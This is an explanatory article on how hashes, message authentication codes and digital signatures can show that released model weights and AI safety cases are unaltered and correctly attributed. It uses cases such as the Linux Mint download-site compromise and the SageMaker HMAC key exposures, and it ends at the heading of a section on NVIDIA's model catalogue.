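# Authenticating the origin of model weights and safety documents without encryption

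## What signatures and message authentication codes establish

Data authentication is the part of cryptography concerned with a file's integrity and attribution. Integrity means that the bytes have not changed since somebody authenticated them. Attribution means showing which key holder authenticated them, in a way an outsider can check. Encryption, by contrast, keeps the contents secret. The main tools of authentication are the message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only holders of a shared secret key can make or check, and the digital signature, which one party makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Software projects have signed their releases for decades, and AI developers have started to sign their models. The same tools work on documents containing the safety arguments for those models.

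An engineer at a hospital wants to run an openly released language model on the hospital's own machines. She downloads the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. She gets them from a mirror, a server where somebody other than the publisher keeps copies. The mirror also has a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and a system card, the developer's published report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. None of these files is secret. She wants to know whether they are the bytes the publisher released, who vouched for them, and whether the documents' claims are true. Cryptography can show whether the bytes are the same, but it can show who vouched for them only if she already knows something about the publisher's key. It cannot show whether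 the safety case is true.

A recipient can't determine from the weights alone who produced a model or whether someone has altered it. When Google announced the first stable version of a software library for signing models, it called a model an "uninspectable collection of weights" and said that, between training and use, an attacker could alter the weights slightly, build in a backdoor that only certain inputs trigger, or plant code that runs when a program loads the file. A safety case is readable, but a reader can't see whether someone has changed a figure in a table of test results.

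### Hash functions

MACs and signatures both use a hash function, which takes a file of any length and returns a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-page memo or several hundred gigabytes of weights. Changing a single bit of the input produces a digest with no visible relation to the old one.

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which US federal agencies follow, specifies that a hash function should be one-way and collision-resistant. A hash function is one-way if nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest specified in advance, and collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest. Cryptographers usually name a third property, second-preimage resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest as a given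 existing file.

Finding a collision takes far less computation than finding a second preimage, and the two help different attackers. For a digest of *n* bits, finding a second preimage by brute force takes about 2ⁿ attempts, because every attempt has to match one particular digest. Finding a collision takes only about 2ⁿᐟ², because any two attempts may match each other. For SHA-256 these figures are 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹²⁸, both far out of reach. An attacker who runs the engineer's mirror did not make the original weights, so he needs a second preimage. A collision is useful to somebody who helped prepare the original. A contractor could build two versions of a file with the same digest, get the harmless one approved, and swap in the other later. A dishonest developer could likewise give an outside evaluator one set of weights and the public another. Any verifier who does not fully trust the people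 behind the file, including many readers of safety documents, therefore needs collision resistance.

### Message authentication codes

Computing a digest requires no secret, so anyone can do it, including an attacker. A digest alone therefore cannot show where a file came from. A MAC adds a secret key. The sender computes a tag from the key and the file, and the receiver, who holds the same key, recomputes the tag and compares it with the one received.

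The most widely used construction is HMAC, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti designed in 1996. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a NIST draft meant to replace the institute's older HMAC standard, define the tag *T* for a key *K* and a message *M* as:

T = HMAC(K, M) = H( (K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M ) )

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and ⊕ is exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and outputs 1 wherever they differ. K₀ is the key adjusted to the size of the blocks H processes, which is 512 bits for SHA-256. The sender adds zeros to the end of a shorter key, and hashes a longer key with H before adding the zeros. The pads ipad and opad are fixed, public strings that fill a block by repeating the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5C, respectively. The sender XORs K₀ with ipad, appends the file and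 hashes the result, then XORs K₀ with opad, appends the first hash and hashes again.

HMAC's second, outer hash prevents an attack that works on the simpler construction H(K ‖ M). SHA-256 processes its input from left to right, and the digest is its internal state when the input ends. Anyone who sees the tag can continue the calculation from that state and produce a valid tag for the original file with extra material at the end, without learning the key. A stranger could then append a paragraph to a safety case, after a few bytes of padding, and give the altered file a valid tag.

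HMAC with SHA-256 gives 128 bits of security against forgery, so an attacker needs on the order of 2^128 operations. Shortening the tag weakens this, because an attacker who can try 2^t different tags has a 2^(t−λ) probability of guessing a λ-bit tag. Sönmez Turan and Brandão give the example of a system that uses 64-bit tags and tolerates a 1 in 2^40 chance of forgery. It has to retire the key after 2^24 (about 17 million) failed checks.

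A MAC doesn't help the hospital engineer much, because she and the publisher share no secret key. If the publisher posted the key on its website, every reader could make valid tags as well as check them. Even in a closed group, a valid tag shows only that someone with the key made it. As Sönmez Turan and Brandão put it, the assurance a MAC gives does not transfer to third parties. A public file needs a method that lets anyone check its origin without also letting them forge it.

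### Digital signatures

Signatures get there by splitting the key in two. Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019), in *Seems Legit*, describe a signature scheme as three algorithms:

- **Key generation** produces a pair of keys: a private key *sk*, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have.
- **Signing** takes the private key and a message *m* and produces a signature *s*.
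- **Verification** takes the public key, the message and the signature, and outputs success or failure.

A signature scheme is correct if every signature the key's owner makes properly passes verification, except with negligible probability. In most schemes the signer hashes the message and then signs the digest, so the signature's security depends on the hash function. If two files share a digest, a signature on one is also valid for the other. In its 2023 standard, NIST approves three families of signature algorithm (RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA) and says it does not expect any of them to withstand a large quantum computer.

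Nearly every signature scheme aims for a security goal called existential unforgeability under an adaptive chosen-message attack. The goal is defined by a game. A challenger makes a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker may then ask for signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. He wins if he can produce a valid signature on any message he never asked to have signed. The scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

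This definition is strong because it allows the attacker more than he would normally get. Even if he has collected every release the publisher ever signed, and persuaded the publisher to sign a thousand files of his choosing, he still cannot produce a valid signature on a backdoored model the publisher never signed. The guarantee holds only as long as the private key stays secret.

### Why secrecy is a separate matter

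Signatures and message authentication codes do not hide the file. The verifier needs the original message to run the check, and NIST describes the signer providing it along with the signature. A publisher can therefore sign a system card and leave it readable by everyone.

Encryption alone does not guarantee a file's integrity or origin, because an attacker may be able to alter the ciphertext without knowing the key. Many ciphers stretch the key into a long run of random-looking bits, called the keystream, and XOR it with the file. Decryption XORs the same keystream again. If an attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, the corresponding bit flips in the decrypted file, the rest of the file is unchanged, and no error appears.

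Encryption alone does not reveal tampering. Suppose an encrypted table of test results contains the word FAIL at a position an attacker can guess. In the usual encoding of text, FAIL and PASS differ by the four bytes 16 00 1A 1F. Without knowing the key, the attacker can XOR those bytes into the ciphertext at that position, and the reader will decrypt a table that shows PASS. Weights are just as vulnerable, because a floating-point number stores its sign in a single bit, and flipping that bit turns a weight into its negative. Some modern ciphers detect this kind of tampering, but only because they also compute an authentication tag alongside the ciphertext.

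Encryption also fails to show origin. With public-key encryption, anybody can encrypt a file to the engineer's public key, so successful decryption is no evidence of who sent it. With a shared key, an open release would mean giving the key to every reader, and any reader could then encrypt a different file. The encrypted connection between a browser and a download site (TLS, the lock in the address bar) protects the file only in transit, so it doesn't reveal whether somebody had already replaced the file on the server.

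### An attacker who controls the download site

Suppose an attacker breaks into the site the engineer uses and can change anything on it. The attacker replaces the weights file F with an altered file F′.

In the simplest arrangement, the site posts the digest H(F) beside the download link so that users can compare it with the digest of the file they receive. This exposes an altered file F′ only if the attacker leaves the posted digest unchanged. In that case, the engineer computes H(F′), sees that it differs from H(F), and rejects the file. A more careful attacker computes H(F′), which takes a few minutes at most, and posts it in place of H(F). The engineer then finds that the two digests match and loads the altered model.

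Suppose the publisher signs the file F, and the engineer already has the publisher's public key, perhaps from an earlier release or from a colleague who received it in person. If the attacker substitutes F′ and keeps the old signature, verification fails because that signature is for F. If he signs F′ with his own key, verification also fails because the engineer checks against the publisher's key. He can post his own public key on the site with a notice that the publisher has changed keys, but this works only if she believes the notice. He can also delete the signature and hope she accepts the file without one, which in practice she may well do. To produce a valid signature on F′ under the publisher's key, he would have to win the unforgeability game or steal the private key.

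An attacker can still offer an older release that the publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, and the signature check will succeed. The engineer therefore needs a separate way to know which release is current.

| What the attacker does | Digest posted beside the file | Signature, public key taken from the same site | Signature, public key obtained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the file only | Check fails | Check fails | Check fails |
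| Replaces the file and everything posted with it | Check succeeds | Check succeeds | Check fails |
| Offers an older genuine release with its own digest or signature | Check succeeds | Check succeeds | Check succeeds |
| Steals the publisher's private key and signs the altered file | No key involved | Check succeeds | Check succeeds |

The middle columns matter most. If the engineer checks a signature against a key from the compromised site, the signature gives her no more assurance than a digest from that site.

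Something very close to this happened to Linux Mint, a free operating system, on 20 February 2016. Attackers broke into the project's website through WordPress and pointed the download links for one edition at their own copy, which contained malware. *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's records of such attacks, reports that hundreds of people downloaded it and that the attackers had compromised the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys.

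Accounts differ on whether the attackers also changed the posted digests, usually called checksums on download pages. gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* said in an update that they had, so that the bad copy would pass the check. Hackaday's *Linux Mint Hacked Briefly Bad ISOs Compromised Forum* (2016) said that the posted checksums did not match the bad file, and that anybody who compared them should have noticed. It added that attackers in control of the site could have changed the checksums, and that most people are too lazy to check. Under either account, the checksums could protect users only if the attackers left them unchanged.

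Linux Mint had in fact signed its releases. According to *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, a commentary from the time, the project's mirrors carried a list of SHA-256 digests together with a signature over the list, while the download page had no word about either. The remedy existed, and hardly any user had a way of knowing it. (The commentary goes wrong on one point. It holds that making a backdoored copy with the same MD5 digest as the genuine one would not be difficult. MD5 is an old hash function for which collisions are cheap, but matching a file that already exists takes a second preimage, and nobody has published a practical way to find one for MD5. The attackers needed neither, since they could simply edit the page.)

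### The objection that a published hash is enough

People who run software repositories often doubt that signatures are worth the trouble. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) reports having had this conversation four or five times in a month. The doubters point out that the connection already uses TLS, the registry already hashes its files, and the user's own configuration already records the expected hash. Nesbitt concedes that a signature adds very little that anybody can see on an ordinary day.

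A digest is good evidence of integrity if it reaches an engineer by a route the attacker does not control. If the publisher prints the digest of its weights in a journal article and she types it in from the paper copy, an attacker on the download site needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest. If she recorded the digest when she first downloaded the model, she can also detect any later change to the file.

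A recipient who checks a file against a digest must trust the route by which the digest arrived, and she needs a trustworthy route again for every file and every revision. A publisher may issue a dozen variants of a model in a year and amend its safety case after each round of tests. With signatures she needs a trustworthy route only once, for the public key, and each new signature can then come from anywhere, including a mirror or a stranger's memory stick. This is especially useful because models pass through many hands. Google writes that different teams, possibly at different companies, usually train a large model, adapt it and build it into an application, and it recommends a check each time the model changes hands.

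A digest the engineer recorded herself has a different weakness. As Nesbitt observes, it shows that the bytes have not changed since she recorded it, but not that they were ever the right ones. If the attacker altered the file before she first downloaded it, she recorded the digest of the altered file, and every later check of that file will pass. A bare digest also doesn't identify who released the file. If the model turns out to be dangerous and the company denies having released it, the digest in her notes doesn't prove otherwise, whereas a signature under the company's known key is evidence she can show to somebody else.

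### Why the verifier fixes the key first

So far the engineer has started with the publisher's key and checked whether the signature fits it. It is a mistake to start with the signature instead, find which key it fits, and read off the name attached to that key. There are two reasons for this, one simple and one subtle.

A valid signature does not by itself establish who signed, because anyone can make a key pair and put any name on it. NIST gives the example of a person who signs a message with a fresh key and claims that the signer was the President of the United States. The signature would verify. Without independent assurance of who owns the key, the verifier can be deceived by anyone who lies about their name. One source of assurance is a certificate, which is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. Checking the certificate requires the authority's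 public key, so the verifier always has to start with a key she already trusts. NIST also allows less formal methods, such as handing over the key directly with proof of identity.

Replacing a publisher's signature is especially easy with open releases. Because the file is public, anyone can remove the signature, sign the same bytes themselves, and present the model as their own work.

One signature can verify under more than one public key. In the unforgeability game, the challenger picks a key honestly and the attacker has to produce something new under that key. The game doesn't cover other keys, so an attacker may still be able to carry out key substitution, which means building a new key pair around an existing signature so that it verifies under the new public key. Chevalier and Kourjieh (2007) point out in *Key Substitution in the Symbolic Analysis of Cryptographic Protocols (extended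 version)* that the intruder can then claim to have issued a message that somebody else signed.

An attacker can construct his own RSA key pair under which a publisher's existing signature is valid. An RSA public key is a pair (n, e), and a signature *s* on a digest *h* is valid if sᵉ leaves remainder *h* when divided by *n*. Suppose the publisher's public key is (55, 3) and the digest is 7. The publisher's signature is 28, which is valid because 28³ = 21,952 leaves remainder 7 when divided by 55. The attacker knows 28 and 7, since both are public, and looks for another modulus and exponent that satisfy the same condition. The pair (65, 11) works because 28¹¹ also leaves remainder 7 when divided by 65. He chose 65 himself, so he knows that it is 5 × 13 and can calculate the matching private exponent, 35, which completes his key pair. At realistic key sizes, he chooses the prime factors of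 his modulus so that the equation for the exponent is easy to solve.

Requiring the attacker to prove that he holds the private key doesn't stop him, because he does hold it. Correctly written software is also vulnerable, so this can't be patched as a programming error. Jackson and colleagues list the schemes that allow the attack, including both common forms of RSA signature and the older DSA, which Linux Mint appears to have been using in 2016. Ed25519 (the best-known form of EdDSA) does not allow it, and neither does ECDSA when everyone uses the same fixed starting point on the curve. In a worse variant, the attacker finds a new key under which the old signature is valid for a different message.

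An early draft of the protocol for Let's Encrypt, a service that issues website certificates automatically, was vulnerable to key substitution. The draft asked applicants to place a signed challenge on the site they claimed to run, and its designers assumed that a signature verifies under only one key. *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures* (Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack. The attacker finds a signed challenge that the real owner has left in place, constructs a new key pair under which the signature verifies, and claims the challenge as his own. The service then issues him a certificate for the owner's website.

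Newer signature schemes do not reliably prevent key substitution. Among the quantum-resistant candidates that Cremers and colleagues examined, Dilithium prevented it, but the version of Falcon submitted by then did not. Cremers and colleagues also propose a general fix that adds one digest to each signature. *On the (In)Security of the BUFF Transform* (2024) notes that NIST's later call for further quantum-resistant schemes listed such features as "additional desirable security properties".

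Key substitution does not threaten the engineer if she fixes the expected key before she looks at the signature, because she will reject any other key, even one that verifies it. Anyone who uses the signature itself to identify the signer is at risk, such as an archive that files signed models under whichever key verifies them. Choosing Ed25519 would protect the archive from key substitution, but an attacker could still sign the same public bytes again with a different key.

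Fixing the key assumes that its owner generated it honestly. Jackson and colleagues describe how a dishonest signer can create an ECDSA key and a signature that is valid for two messages of the signer's choice. They also describe how some implementations of Ed25519 accept weak keys under which one signature is valid for almost any message. With such a key, a publisher could sign a cautious safety case and later produce a bolder one under the same signature. Software that rejects weak keys prevents the Ed25519 attack, and an outsider who kept the original file could at least compare it with the second one.

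### What a valid check leaves open

If the engineer had the right key beforehand, the signature is valid, and the release is the current one, she knows that the holder of that key signed exactly these bytes. But a developer can train a model on poisoned data without noticing, or release one that gives dangerous medical advice because nobody tested for it, and sign it in good faith with a valid signature. Google's claim that signing during training and checking before every use "guarantees that each model user can trust the model" is therefore too strong, even on its assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

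Sometimes the person authorized to sign is the attacker. The release archive of xz, a widely used compression tool, carried a backdoor that depended on a build script missing from the public source code. As Nesbitt recounts, the attacker was a maintainer the project trusted to prepare that archive by hand. A signature from that maintainer would have passed every check in this section's table. Catching the backdoor would have required comparing the archive with its supposed source, which checks how the file was made rather than who signed it.

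The same goes for documents. If a safety case reports that a model refused 99% of harmful requests, a valid signature shows that the publisher endorses that claim, but the true figure could be 60%. To check, somebody has to rerun the tests on the same weights, or at least obtain the records of the original run. The signature does make it harder for the publisher to claim later that somebody else forged the 99% figure.

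## A safety case authenticated with a shared key

A safety case may pass among a few organisations before publication. Unlike the hospital engineer and the publisher, these organisations can agree on a secret key in advance, so a MAC looks like a reasonable way to protect the file. In an invented example, a developer has trained a model, an outside evaluator has tested it, and a regulator must decide whether the developer may release it. The three exchange drafts of the safety case through an online folder, and all hold the same 256-bit HMAC key, K.

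In the evaluator's tests, the model completed 13 of 40 simulated cyberattacks. The developer writes this into the safety case M, computes the tag T = HMAC(K, M), and puts both in the folder. The regulator downloads them, recomputes the tag and finds that it matches.

### Forgery by an outsider

An intruder gets into the folder and changes 13 to 3. The regulator's computation now gives a different tag, so the check fails, as it would for the evaluator or the developer. The intruder can't work out the right tag without K, so he has to guess, and one guess at a λ-bit tag is right with probability 2^−λ.

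| Tag length | Chance that one guess succeeds | Time to try every value at a million guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 64 bits | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | about 585,000 years |
| 128 bits | 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years |
| 256 bits | 1 in 1.2 × 10^77 | about 4 × 10^63 years |

A forger can't test a guessed tag on his own computer because testing it takes the key K, so he has to submit each guess to somebody who holds it. An automatic server might check a million guesses a second, in which case he would find a valid 32-bit tag in about an hour. An official who opens a few drafts a month would allow him only a few guesses a month.

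Sönmez Turan and Brandão set 32 bits as the minimum for a shortened tag and ask for a careful risk analysis before anyone goes below 64. They also require the tag length to stay the same while the key is in use. If the regulator accepted both long and short tags, the intruder would submit short ones. There is little reason to shorten a document's tag, since the full 256 bits take up only 32 bytes.

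### Forgery by a key holder

The evaluator has K, so it can change 13 to 23, compute HMAC(K, M′) for the altered file M′, and leave the file and its tag in the folder as the developer's latest draft. The regulator's check will succeed. The developer can likewise produce a version with 3 and attribute it to the evaluator, and an official at the regulator can alter the draft that the other two will download next. The check only detects tampering by people who don't have the key.

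Suppose a newspaper obtains two versions, one with 13 and one with 3, each with its tag. The evaluator calls the second a forgery by the developer, and the developer calls the first a forgery by the evaluator. The newspaper can't check either tag without K. If somebody gives it K, it will find that both tags are valid but still won't know who wrote either version. HMAC involves no randomness, so all three organisations would compute the same tag for the same file, and the tag doesn't show which of them computed it.

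Writing the author's name into the safety case doesn't help, because a forger can write it too. Switching to another MAC algorithm doesn't help either. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* lists three approved general-purpose MACs (HMAC, KMAC and CMAC), and each relies on a secret key shared by the originator and the receiver. The folder's access log might show who uploaded which version, but then the evidence comes from the log and whoever runs it.

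The key holders can learn slightly more about who wrote a version than the newspaper can. The regulator knows which versions it wrote itself, so it can narrow the author of any other version down to the developer or the evaluator. If only two parties held the key, each would know that the other had made any valid tag it hadn't made itself. This is why MACs work well between two parties, but a third key holder is enough to prevent them from identifying the author this way.

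Once the newspaper has seen the key, it could also have written any later version. A developer who regrets something it wrote could leak K on purpose, after which anyone could have written any document authenticated with K. A company that signs its documents can try a similar excuse by claiming that someone stole its private key, but it then has to admit losing a key that only it was supposed to hold.

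### The SageMaker keys

A documented parallel involves code and model files rather than a safety case. The Python library for SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running machine-learning models, used HMAC to protect files that users kept in Amazon's online storage. In 2026, three separate disclosures reported that the library exposed the HMAC key to people who should not have had it.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026), an entry dated 2 February from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns a query for a training job's details that returned the key in readable form. According to OSV's *SageMaker Python SDK has Exposed HMAC*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, an attacker could use the key to forge stored code, which the service would then run without reporting an integrity error.

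The second disclosure, AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026), came in May and concerned the component that prepares models for use. The library had stored the key in the settings of the container (the packaged environment in which the model runs), which three kinds of query returned. Anyone who could make such a query and write to the folder with the model files could swap in a malicious model with a valid tag. Upgrading the library did not remove keys that earlier versions had stored, so AWS advised users to rebuild their existing models as well. AWS also disclosed that another component had loaded model files without checking any tag.

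In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) described the same weakness in pipelines, which are stored sequences of processing steps. A user could read the key in a colleague's pipeline definition, forge a file, and have it run as part of the colleague's work. In each case, AWS described a possible attack but did not report that anyone had carried it out.

Careless storage explains part of this, but the MAC made carelessness likely, because a program that checks a MAC needs the secret key, so the key has to be copied everywhere a check happens. In the newer version of its library, AWS fixed the September flaw by replacing HMAC with ECDSA signatures. The private key now stays on the user's machine, and the stored pipeline holds only a public key, which a colleague can read without being able to forge anything.

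The developer, the evaluator and the regulator would each have the same difficulty. Each has employees, servers and perhaps contractors, and everyone who can read K belongs on the list of possible authors. (An organisation has a related problem when several employees share one account for signing, even though it uses signatures.)

### A separate key for each verifier

The obvious fix is for the developer to share one key with the evaluator and a different key with the regulator, and to attach a tag made with each key to every draft. The evaluator then no longer has the key that the regulator uses to check the developer's drafts, so it can't pass off its own version as the developer's.

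The number of keys and tags grows with the number of verifiers:

| Arrangement | 3 verifiers | 1,000 verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| One key shared by everybody | 1 key, 1 tag (32 bytes) | 1 key, 1 tag (32 bytes) |
| The issuer shares a different key with each verifier | 3 keys, 3 tags (96 bytes) | 1,000 keys, 1,000 tags (32,000 bytes) |
| Every pair shares a key, so that anyone can issue documents | 6 keys, 3 tags | 500,500 keys, 1,000 tags |
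| The issuer signs with Ed25519 | 1 key pair, 1 signature (64 bytes) | 1 key pair, 1 signature (64 bytes) |

In 2001, Boneh, Durfee and Franklin, in *Lower Bounds for Multicast Message Authentication*, dismissed the scheme with one tag per receiver as not very practical because its tags take up so much room. They were considering broadcasting, where the objection is sound because 32,000 bytes of tags would be more than twenty times the size of a typical internet packet. But 32,000 bytes hardly matters next to a file of several hundred gigabytes, or even a safety case with a few charts in it. The scheme also takes little computation, because the developer can hash the file once and compute a thousand tags on the digest.

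Distributing the keys is a bigger obstacle. The developer has to know every verifier in advance and get a secret to each of them safely, so a reader who finds the file later can't verify it.

The recipient also can't prove a document's origin to anyone else. Suppose the evaluator goes to court with a draft, its tag, and the key it shares with the developer. The tag is valid, but the evaluator could have written the draft and tagged it with that key. The court has only the evaluator's word that it didn't. If the regulator produced the same draft with a valid tag under its own key, the court would have better evidence, because the developer could then deny the draft only by accusing both of them of fabricating it. That evidence depends on the court's trust in two witnesses, and the cryptography adds fairly little to it.

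Separate keys also give the developer a new way to deceive the recipients, by sending the evaluator a version with 13 and the regulator a version with 3, each with a valid tag for its recipient. If the two compare their copies, they will see the difference, but neither can prove to the other what the developer sent. With signatures, they could exchange files and verify that the developer had signed both.

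Treaty monitoring involves much the same distrust. Under a ban on nuclear tests, one country might place seismic sensors on another's territory. If the sensor and the monitoring country share a MAC key, the host country can't alter the readings, but the monitoring country can fabricate readings of an explosion and tag them, and the rest of the world can't tell which country is lying. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a solution that chains two or more private authentication channels so that each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommends public-key authentication where many countries take part. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a device for monitoring warheads that combines secret-key and public-key methods. It checks that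 data came from genuine monitoring equipment, signs them, and sends them to the host for review before the monitoring party gets them.

### Why a short tag for many verifiers amounts to a signature

One short tag could replace a thousand if a thousand verifiers, each with a different key, could all check it. Boneh and colleagues studied whether this is possible. In their model, the sender has one key, each of n receivers has its own, and every receiver can check the same tag. The scheme must also resist collusion, so a coalition of receivers that pools its keys and obtains the sender's tags on messages of its choice must not be able to produce a tag on a new message that any receiver outside the coalition would accept.

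They showed that anyone who had such a scheme with a short enough tag could turn it into a signature scheme. The sender generates keys for n imaginary receivers, flips a coin for each receiver, and publishes the keys of those whose coins land heads. The published keys together form the public key, and the sender's own key is the private key. To sign a message, the sender computes its tag. A verifier accepts the signature if the tag is valid under every published key.

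A forger who has read the public key is in the same position as a coalition of all the heads receivers. To forge a signature, he needs a tag that passes under all their keys. If it also passes under the key of even one tails receiver, he has fooled a receiver outside the coalition, which the scheme's security rules out. He can therefore succeed only with a tag that every heads receiver accepts and every tails receiver rejects, matching the coin flips exactly.

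If tags are short, there is almost certainly no tag that matches the set of receivers produced by the coin flips. For a given message, each possible tag is accepted by one particular set of receivers. With n receivers, the coin flips could have produced any of 2^n sets, but tags of n − m bits can match at most 2^(n−m) of them. The chance that some tag matches the set produced is therefore at most 2^−m. Boneh and colleagues consider m = 80 sufficient. With 1,000 receivers, any secure authentication scheme with tags of up to 920 bits (115 bytes) would then yield a signature scheme.

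This calculation assumes that the forger chose his message before he saw the public key. If he can choose it afterwards, he can search for a message that suits the coin flips. To allow for this, the sender first hashes each message to 160 bits, and m rises to 240. The forger has 2^160 digests to choose from, each with at most a 2^−240 chance of working, so his overall chance is again no more than 2^−80. The limit for 1,000 receivers falls to 760 bits.

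Short tags for many receivers do exist. An ordinary signature is one, since everybody can check it and no coalition can forge it. Boneh and colleagues concluded that a tag as short as a signature but much faster to compute would require an unexpected advance in signature design. The result does not restrict tags for a handful of receivers, because n − 80 is negative when n is 3, and three separate tags are enough in that case.

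A shorter tag is possible if only a few receivers will ever collude. Boneh and colleagues describe a construction by Canetti and others whose tags, once adapted to their definition of security, have a length in bits of

4e(κ + 1) · ln n · ln(1/ε)

where κ is the largest number of colluders, ε is the probability of failure, and e is about 2.718. For 1,000 verifiers, three colluders and a failure probability of 2^−40, this comes to about 8,300 bits, or roughly 1,040 bytes. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes and resists any number of colluders.

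Boneh and colleagues objected to signatures because they are slow to compute and because they provide non-repudiation, which lets a receiver prove to a third party who sent the message. In their example, a television channel's viewers want to be sure that a programme comes from the channel but don't need to prove it to anyone else. The regulator may well need to prove who wrote the safety case, so here non-repudiation is a reason to use a signature.

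### Releasing the key after the message

The sender can also keep the key secret until the message has arrived and then publish the key, so that everybody can check the tag but only the sender could have made it. *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) describes a protocol that does this for live broadcasts.

The sender begins by making a chain of keys. It picks a random last key K_N and applies a one-way function F repeatedly, so that K_i = F(K_{i+1}), until it reaches K_0. Anyone with one key can compute all the earlier ones but cannot feasibly compute a later one. The sender signs K_0 with an ordinary digital signature, or delivers it by some other authenticated route, and the receivers keep it as their starting point.

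The sender then uses the keys in the reverse of the order it made them, starting with K_1. It divides time into short intervals, say one second each, and assigns one key to each interval. During interval i, it tags its packets with a MAC key derived from K_i, and it publishes K_i itself d intervals later. With d = 3, it publishes the key for second 10 in second 13.

A receiver must check that a packet arrived before the key became public, because after that anyone could have made the tag. Its clock only needs to be loosely synchronised with the sender's. The receiver notes its own time when it sends the sender a request, and the reply contains the sender's time. The difference between the two times, plus an allowance for drift, is the most the sender's clock could be ahead. Suppose that limit is half a second. If a packet tagged in second 10 arrives when the receiver's clock shows 11.2, the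 sender's clock shows at most 11.7. The sender can't have published the key yet, so the receiver stores the packet. If the packet arrives at 12.8, the sender's clock might already show 13.3, so the receiver should discard the packet.

When K_10 arrives, the receiver applies F to it and checks that the result leads back to a key it already trusts. It then derives the MAC key and checks the stored packets from second 10. If any earlier keys were lost, it computes them from K_10. A slow network can make the receiver discard genuine packets but never accept a forged one.

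This suits a live broadcast well because the sender attaches only one short tag to each packet, however many receivers there are, and each receiver waits only a few intervals before checking it. Boneh and colleagues had already pointed out that schemes of this kind get below the limit on tag length in their model because the schemes use timing, which the model leaves out.

Suppose a developer posts a safety case and its tag on a website on 1 March and publishes the key three seconds later. An engineer who downloads the file in June finds a valid tag and a key that traces back correctly to K_0. She still can't be sure the file came from the developer, because anybody could have used the published key in April to tag an altered version. Under the protocol's rule, she has to treat the file as unauthenticated.

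The developer could hold the key back for a year, but nobody could check the file until then, and anyone who got the file after the key came out would be in the engineer's position. A trustworthy record that the file and its tag existed before the key came out would help, though the engineer would then be relying on whoever kept the record. TESLA also usually starts with a signature on K_0, so a developer who can run it can normally sign the safety case directly. Perrig and colleagues state that a receiver can know a stream is authentic without being able to prove it to a third party, so even a receiver who was listening on 1 March can't use the tag to prove the file's origin to anyone else.

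### Where a MAC is the better choice

MACs are much faster than signatures. In 2005, Perrig and colleagues described symmetric cryptography, in which both sides share a key, as three to five orders of magnitude more efficient than public-key methods. The gap is still large, and it matters to a server that authenticates millions of small messages. It matters far less for model weights because hashing the whole file takes minutes either way, and signing the digest adds only about a millisecond.

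MAC tags are also smaller than signatures, and the difference will grow as publishers move to quantum-resistant ones. An HMAC-SHA256 tag takes 32 bytes, or 16 if truncated. A signature under ML-DSA, the standard based on Dilithium, takes at least 2,420 bytes. That is a serious burden for a radio sensor that sends a few bytes at a time, but negligible for a PDF.

No known quantum attack breaks HMAC when the key is long enough. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still infeasible. Shor's algorithm would let a large quantum computer recover an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key. Some MACs are secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and Ostrev's *An introduction to the theory of unconditionally secure message authentication* proves that a short secret key is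 enough. However, Boneh and colleagues note that such a key can authenticate only a small number of messages. An evaluator and a developer who already share a key could reasonably prefer HMAC for its quantum resistance, but a developer that publishes to strangers has to use a quantum-resistant signature.

Some parties want deniability, which a shared key can provide. A developer may wish to send an evaluator a frank early draft that lists everything wrong with a model. A MAC under a key that only those two hold assures the evaluator that the draft is genuine. If the draft leaks, a newspaper can't use the tag to prove who wrote it, since the evaluator could have made the tag. Designated-verifier signatures give the same deniability without a shared key, because the chosen recipient could have produced the same signature. Emails, server logs and the contents of the draft might still reveal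 the author. Deniability also has a disadvantage for the public, because an employee of the evaluator who wanted to expose a suppressed finding would have no cryptographic proof of where it came from. It defeats the purpose of a published safety case, since a developer that publishes one is asking people to hold it to what it wrote.

A shared key is adequate when the people who check the files never need to prove anything to an outsider and don't suspect one another. Perrig and colleagues give nearly the same rule for broadcasts, where a plain group key is sufficient if the members can trust each other not to impersonate the sender. The clearest example is an organisation that checks its own storage, such as a developer that keeps old model weights in a data centre, computes a tag for each file, and recomputes the tags every month to detect changes. The developer should include each file's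 name and version in the data it tags, because otherwise someone could swap two files along with their tags without being noticed. It should also keep the key on a separate machine, out of reach of anyone who can write to the storage.

SageMaker's users were also checking files in their own organisation's account. But several people could use that account, and some of them could both read the key and overwrite the files. AWS treated the possibility that one of them would attack a colleague as a security flaw.

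## NVIDIA's model catalogue and the signed list of file hashes

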